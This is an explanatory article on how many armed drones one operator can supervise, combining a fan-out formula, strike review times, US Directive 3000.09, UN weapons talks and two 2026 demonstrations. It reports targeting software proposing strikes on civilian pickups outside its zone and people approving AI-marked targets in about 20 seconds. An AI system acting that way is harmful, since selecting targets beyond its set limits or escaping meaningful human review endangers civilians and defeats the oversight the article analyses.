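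The last step is weighing harm against advantage, which requires the operator to know what the strike would achieve. Destroying a truck may matter a great deal while it is bringing ammunition to a battle and very little an hour later. If only the commander knows how much it matters, the operator has to ask.

No single minimum review time suits every strike. A strike on a tank firing from an empty field may need only a few seconds of review, while a strike on a house that soldiers are using may need many minutes.

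### How a minimum review time caps fan-out

If every interaction has to last at least a certain time, the formula sets a limit that no interface can exceed:

fan-out ≤ NT ÷ minimum interaction time + 1

With the imaginary drone's neglect time of 240 seconds and a minimum of two minutes, the limit is 240/120 + 1 = 3.

This is too strict for most drones, because most alerts don't lead to a strike. The imaginary drone reports 3 real targets and 12 false alarms an hour. Suppose the operator can dismiss each false alarm in 20 seconds but must spend two minutes deciding whether to strike each real target. The average interaction then takes (12 × 20 + 3 × 120)/15 = 40 seconds, and fan-out is 240/40 + 1 = 7.

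| Minimum strike review | Average interaction | Fan-out | Most strike reviews one person can do in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 20 s | 13 | 180 |
| 1 min | 28 s | 9.6 | 60 |
| 2 min | 40 s | 7 | 30 |
| 5 min | 76 s | 4.2 | 12 |
| 10 min | 136 s | 2.8 | 6 |

The last column assumes that the operator does nothing else. It doesn't depend on the number of drones, so an operator who needs five minutes per strike can review 12 strikes an hour whether there are 4 drones or 400.

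A minimum interaction time also changes which improvements are worth making. With 20-second reviews, eliminating every false alarm would raise fan-out from 13 to 61. With five-minute strike reviews, doing so would raise it only from 4.2 to 5, because the real targets take up most of the operator's time.

These figures leave out waiting time, which long reviews increase. An alert that arrives during a five-minute review may have to wait several minutes, and a real target may be gone by then.

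Two people can shorten the review by dividing it, for instance if one identifies the target while the other looks for civilians. If they finish in two and a half minutes, the drone waits half as long, but the strike still takes five minutes of human work, so a ratio of drones to operators has to count both people.

### What current rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

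The requirement calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not for manual control (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A person therefore doesn't have to approve every strike. What counts as appropriate involvement can vary with the weapon and the situation. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorize or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

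The directive may soon change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by early September 2026. However, the 2023 text was still the published version in early December. In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgment.

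Congress has considered writing the principle into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defense bill that covers human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. NOTUS points out that the bill does not define human judgment.

States have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts, combined a requirement for human judgment and control with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. The report keeps the requirement for human judgment and control and specifies how people should exercise them, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting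 the following week.

States disagree about what this means. Russia told the meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. Austria wanted humans to always remain in control and complained that a few delegations had weakened the text at the last minute. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

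The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter and more specific rules. Its August 2026 working paper supported the draft's measures on human judgment and its ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit (ICRC, 2026). According to the ICRC's summary, the paper also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature." A tank is a military objective by nature, but a house becomes one only through how soldiers use it.

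These are still proposals. On November 21, the convention's members agreed to continue the talks until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because they decide by consensus, any one country can block an agreement.

Directive 3000.09, the Red Cross proposals and the December 2025 draft set no minimum review time or maximum number of drones per operator, and the chair mentioned neither when summarizing the final report. A commander who wants to include a minimum review time in a fan-out calculation therefore has to choose one.

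There are good reasons not to write a single minimum review time or drone-to-operator ratio into law. Two minutes could be far too long when a drone is about to hit the operator's own troops, and too short when the target is a house with people inside. An operator can also wait for a timer to run out without checking anything. A fixed ratio doesn't account for differences in workload, because ten drones over an empty sea may require fewer decisions than one over a city.

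### When people have little time to disagree

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern is that people will approve the targets without verifying them.

Actual reviews may be as short as the 20 seconds assumed for the imaginary drone. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza. The officer mainly checked that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that pace, one reviewer could approve 180 targets an hour, including about 18 errors if the check caught none. The Israeli military disputed the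 account and said its analysts must examine targets independently.

An experiment with a simulated armed drone shows how easily people can give up a correct judgment. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people a series of images for less than a second each, with symbols marking enemies and civilians. Participants then had to identify one of the targets from memory. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer and decide whether to fire.

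When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer about two thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, although the researchers had told them the robot could be wrong. But every participant saw the images only briefly, so the experiment can't show how much the lack of time contributed. Real detectors also do better than chance, and following good advice is often sensible.

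Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had participants inspect X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some with advice from software. In the comparison where the advice came before the inspection, participants performed worse with the shorter time, whether or not they received advice. In the comparison where it came afterward, the shorter time hurt only the performance of those who received no advice.

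This suggests that a drone operator should look at the image before seeing how the software classifies it. That may lengthen the interaction and lower the calculated fan-out, but it lets the operator form an independent opinion.

Rieger and Manzey also found that people working with the software mostly performed worse than the software alone, which is a warning for supporters of human review. But finding a forbidden object in a bag resembles only the first part of a strike review. Software that identifies tanks well may still be unable to judge whether destroying one is worth the expected harm.

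Together, the two experiments suggest that people often defer to software when they are unsure and make worse decisions in a hurry, but neither gives a minimum time for a strike review. An operator who approves whatever the software proposes is not exercising judgment, so a fan-out calculated from such approvals describes a system that effectively has no human review.

### Judging before the drones take off

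The opposing view is that a commander can exercise judgment before the flight by limiting the area, duration and types of target, then let the drones attack without reviewing each strike. Mines and artillery already work similarly, since nobody approves each target at the moment of the explosion.

Setting limits before takeoff may lead to better decisions than a hurried review. A commander with half an hour can study maps, ask intelligence officers whether civilians live in the area and consult a lawyer, while an operator working through a queue has 20 seconds and perhaps a small picture. The limits also still apply if the drone loses its link.

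Directive 3000.09 accommodates this approach. It requires systems to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what their commanders and operators intend. A system that can't do so must stop or seek further input from the operator. The Red Cross has also recommended limits on area, duration and types of target, though it considers them part of human control and not a reason to do without supervision.

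Even Ramos, who opposes leaving lethal decisions to machines in close combat on the ground, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. These places have few civilians and fewer objects to confuse with a target.

The approach works if the commander would make the same decision about everything the drones might attack. One decision can reasonably cover all the tanks in an area without civilians. Pickup trucks are harder because soldiers and farmers drive the same models. People are harder still, since a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target.

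The decision also becomes less reliable with time. A bus traveling at 36 kilometers per hour covers 12 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the commander would have to know about traffic well outside the zone to be sure that no bus could enter it during a 20-minute mission. If the drones may attack for only two minutes, the distance shrinks to 1.2 kilometers. A short time limit can therefore partly replace a later review.

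The basic formula leaves out preparation time if it counts only interactions during the flight. Suppose one person needs 30 minutes to plan each 20-minute mission for a group of 30 drones. That person can keep the group in the air two thirds of the time, which gives an average of 20 drones. Reusing an old plan would raise this average, but nobody would have checked whether the area had changed.

Finally, the software has to stay within the limits. In a Pentagon trial in June 2026, drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated zone, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg report. Human commanders rejected the proposals. A Pentagon official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to recognize white Toyota pickups in the desert.

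A separate program that blocks every strike outside the zone could have prevented these attacks without human involvement, but not if the same pickups had been parked inside the zone. So limits set in advance reduce the number of possible mistakes, and a later review can catch some of the rest.

### Five drones and one button

Two demonstrations from 2026 show how differently people can divide their judgment between the time before release and the time after it.

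The first took place on a farm in Maryland. Auterion, the software company that also coordinated the Pentagon experiment in January, had put a working British tank from the Cold War at the end of a cornfield. An operator launched five small drones with a slight movement of the remote control, enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera on a handheld screen, and marked five spots on the tank. The operator then lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button.

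From then on, the drones controlled the attack. Each followed its own spot in the image and would have kept following it if the tank had moved. They flew the remaining 200 meters and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges that simulated explosives.

The operator interacted with the group twice, once to launch it and once to order the attack. The attack order involved five aim points but only one decision about a target. If it took 20 seconds, the average of four seconds per drone would not be the time the operator took to judge a target. Had the drones attacked five different vehicles, the operator would have needed to identify and check each one.

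The operator had little time to supervise the drones after pressing the button. At an assumed speed of 20 meters per second, they would have reached the tank in ten seconds. An operator who saw someone walk up to the tank would have had to abort the attack within that time, if the system allowed it. The operator therefore had to make any useful judgment before pressing the button.

The judgment was also unusually easy because the company owned the tank and had placed it there, so the operator did not have to find out whose it was or what destroying it would achieve. An interaction time measured in this demonstration would show how long it takes to order an attack with the controls, but not how long it takes to decide on one in combat.

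Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that a human commander currently always checks a target the AI finds before allowing a strike. The technology can already carry out the whole process without that check, so the speed of the demonstration does not depend on having a person involved. Meier considers the technology's use a political decision.

### One drone and a map

In the second demonstration, the NATO-backed Swedish drone bombed a target it chose itself, as Amir reported in September. The only known human contribution was one interaction before the strike, when a person drew the map that defined the drone's zone. The operator in Maryland, by contrast, had seen the tank and chosen it.

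Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further intervention. The Maryland drones are semi-autonomous during this attack, and the Swedish drone is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people often confuse such categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces use the weapons.

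It is not clear what supervision remained after the Swedish drone's release, and knowing that it hit its target does not settle this. An operator who could watch its video and stop it might have caught a wrong choice. If there was no working link or no way to abort, the map was the last human influence on the strike.

The operator's workload would also grow differently in the two cases. Sending the Swedish drone's map to 40 drones would take hardly more effort than sending it to one, and would allow up to 40 strikes without any more human decisions. Sending 40 drones against separate vehicles with the method used in Maryland would require someone to select each vehicle.

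### What a ratio of drones to operators can mean

The statement that one operator controls many drones can refer to the number launched, the number a person is monitoring or the number whose strikes a person reviews. These can be very different even in a short demonstration:

| | Maryland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 5 | 1 |
| Drones someone could have monitored after release | At most 5, for a few seconds | At most 1 |
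| Individual targets a person is known to have selected or approved | 1 | 0 |

Even the word "supervise" does not make clear which number someone means. The Pentagon official described the human in the June trial as on the loop, but added that a commander confirms the choice of target. That commander is in the loop if the drones have to wait for the confirmation.

Fan-out can represent any of these arrangements, but it measures only what its performance threshold includes. If the imaginary drone only has to keep flying and searching, and needs no attention to do so during the flight, fan-out has no useful limit. If the operator also has to review every alert, at an average of 20 seconds each, fan-out is 13. If every real target needs a five-minute strike review, it falls to about four. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise 40 drones per operator even though that operator could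 properly review the strikes of only four.
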